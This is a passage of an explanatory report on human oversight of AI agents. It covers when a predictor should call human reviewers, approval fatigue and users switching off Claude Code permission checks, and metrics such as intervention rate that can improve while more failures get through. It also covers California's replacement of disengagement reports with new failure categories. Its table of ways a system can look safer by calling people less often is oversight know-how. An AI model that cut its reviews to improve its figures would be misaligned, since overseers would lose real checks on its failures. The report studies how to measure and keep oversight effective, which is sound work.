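False alarms may add to the problem, and they make up a larger share of calls as the agent improves. In the example, 40 of the 135 calls concern a real failure, or about one in three. If the agent improved until only 10 tasks in 1,000 failed, and the predictor's rates stayed the same, eight of 107 calls would concern a real failure, or about one in 13. Reviewers would then have good reason to expect each call to be a false alarm.

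*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how people who repeatedly approve an agent's prompts stop paying close attention (approval fatigue) and tend to accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong (automation bias). Many Claude Code users have removed the prompts. Before automatic checking became the default, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

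But this evidence is mostly about calls that are too frequent, so it also supports the opposite conclusion, that fewer calls would help people concentrate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire with each request and finds that sending them more actions can make the system less safe. In the 1,000-task example, prediction would beat full review if reviewing everything tired people so much that they repaired less than 72% of failures, because they would then fix fewer than the 36 they fix with 135 well-chosen reviews. These results come from models, so they depend on how quickly reviewers really tire.

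Claude Code users also reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. This fits the idea that people look harder at requests that are more likely to need a change, but the evidence is weak because users may reject a safe plan just because they want something else.

A good predictor reduces the number of calls but raises the share that matter, from 5% with random reviews to 30% in the example. These two changes could affect attention in opposite ways. Anthropic's experiment can't separate their effects, because the testers who saw the dangerous command late in a session had both read more prompts and gone longer without seeing any danger.

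A company could plant test cases among the calls, as Weber and Taneja recommend, to find out whether the repair rate is falling before real failures reveal it.

### Measures that improve while safety worsens

Companies use several measures to judge whether a system is getting better, and each of them can improve while more failures get through.

| Measure | How it can improve while safety worsens |
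|---|---|
| Intervention rate | People stop checking, or the system calls them less often |
| Time or distance between interventions | The same, or the system gets easier work |
| Error rate at a given share of work done alone | Reviewers do worse on the rest |
| Total cost, including human time | The calculation puts too low a price on errors |
| Number of severe failures | The period is too short for any to occur, or nobody detects them |

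If the company in the example raises the threshold so that the predictor flags 60% of failures and 4% of good tasks, calls fall from 135 to 68 and the average number of tasks between calls doubles. The share of calls that are justified rises from 30% to 44%, but the number of remaining failures also rises, from 14 to 23.

The error rate at a fixed share of independent work is harder to distort, because the system can't improve it by calling people less often. In the original example, the agent does 865 tasks alone and fails at 10. Suppose a new predictor also leaves it 865 tasks but only five failures, because it catches 45 of the 50 failures. If those 45 are harder to recognize and people repair only 60% of them, 18 remain. The error rate for independent work halves, but total failures rise from 14 to 23.

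Total cost includes both parts of the work, but it depends on the cost assigned to an error. If a review takes 5 units of human time, raising the threshold saves 335 units and lets nine more failures through. The company would count this as an improvement if it set the cost of an error below about 37 units. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this by first requiring a minimum reliability and then choosing the lowest-cost rule that meets it. Their method also allows a separate limit on severe failures.

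Severe failures matter most, but they are too rare to measure quickly. If a system completes 1,000 tasks without one, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). So if a company loosens its supervision and sees no severe failures in the next 1,000 tasks, it still has little evidence that the change was safe.

### California's disengagement reports

In 2014, California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements. People soon used the figures to rank the companies. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that in 2020 Waymo's cars drove 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise's drove 28,520.

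In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. After claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles took away the company's permit to operate without a driver, and Cruise never got it back. This account comes from the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

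One crash doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous per mile than Waymo's. But anyone could hardly have predicted the crash from the 2020 figures, because they counted takeovers during testing, while the crash depended on what a car would do after a collision with nobody in it to take over. Companies also never had to report disengagements for cars in commercial service.

A count of disengagements ignores how serious they are. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the driving software of a Pony.AI test car, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. That shutdown counts the same as a driver taking over as a precaution.

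Companies also count disengagements differently, which is why Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the statistic "messy". The state's own descriptions differ too. The Assembly's paper defines a disengagement as a deactivation because of a technical failure or for safety, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

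The DMV warned in February 2026 that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people kept using them to judge companies. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, criticized the robotaxi developer Nuro because its disengagements rose from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025, while its test mileage fell. Its miles per disengagement dropped from about 2,040 to 650. The software may have become worse, but Nuro may also have tried harder routes or told its drivers to be more cautious, and readers can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

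The new rules, which the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, end disengagement reporting. Companies must instead report:

| Event | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely |
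| Hard braking | During testing, a car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |
| Crash | Any crash that federal rules require the company to report |

Companies must also report their mileage so that the DMV can calculate rates. The rules gave them 120 days to start most of the new reports. If that period began on the day of adoption, it ended in late August 2026.

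The DMV made the change after companies argued that many disengagements were routine and had little to do with safety. The new categories are more closely related to danger, and an immobilization report must include how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a system failure is defined as a malfunction that prevents reliable driving "on a sustained basis", so if a car with working software makes one bad decision and its test driver corrects it, the company might conclude that it has nothing to report. The old rule would have counted that takeover if safety required it.

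The definition of immobilization may also leave out cars that wait for remote advice and then drive on. The Assembly's paper gives Waymo's cars in the power outage as an example of immobilization, but also notes that they eventually completed their trips. If nobody had to drive them, they would not meet the definition, even if they held up a lot of traffic.

Companies have a reason to interpret these definitions narrowly. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying to put cars into commercial service to submit the past year's hard-braking events and either system failures or immobilizations, depending on the type of car.

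An average over all roads can also hide a problem on one kind of road. Waymo's disengagement rate improved in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog, but the rate came from test cars, so it did not measure how safely the commercial service drove on freeways. In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

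### A fair test

To find out whether prediction makes a system more reliable, a company would have to change the timing of the calls and keep everything else the same:

1. It fixes the agent, the predictor and the threshold before the test begins, and uses tasks that played no part in choosing them.
2. It divides the reviewers at random into two groups and gives both the same mix of tasks.
3. In one group, the predictor chooses when to call. In the other, the software calls at random moments.
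4. Both groups spend the same total time on reviews.
5. Independent judges, who do not know which group a task came from, score every result, including those that nobody reviewed.

The company has to divide the reviewers as well as the tasks, because someone who has just had 20 pointless random calls may pay less attention to a good one. The groups need equal time rather than equal numbers of calls, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect. The calls should look the same in both groups. A third group could get predicted calls with an explanation of the suspected problem, to measure how much the explanation adds.

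The test also has to run for weeks at the natural failure rate. A one-afternoon test in which every third task fails would show whether the predictor finds failures, but not whether people stay alert when failures are rare.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. Piatrashyn and colleagues compared predicted with random handovers, but the helper was another model rather than a person who could get bored. Jiang and colleagues tested learned alerts on people, but the fixed rules used for comparison produced more alerts. The PlowPilot study had no group with randomly timed requests.

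The number of tasks needed depends mostly on how often reviewers repair failures. If they repair 90% of failures, as in the example, the test needs about 490 tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 95.6% and 98.6%. If they repair 39%, the difference shrinks and the test needs about 3,600 per group. Both figures assume that results are independent, so a test in which each reviewer handles many tasks would need more tasks.

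Detecting a change in severe failures takes far more tasks. To detect a reduction from one severe failure per 1,000 tasks to one per 2,000, each group would need about 47,000 tasks. Most companies could collect that many only in regular operation, where it would be hard to justify calling reviewers at random for one group if the predictor already seemed to work. They could run the comparison in simulation or with planted failures instead, but reviewers may behave differently when they know nothing real is at stake.
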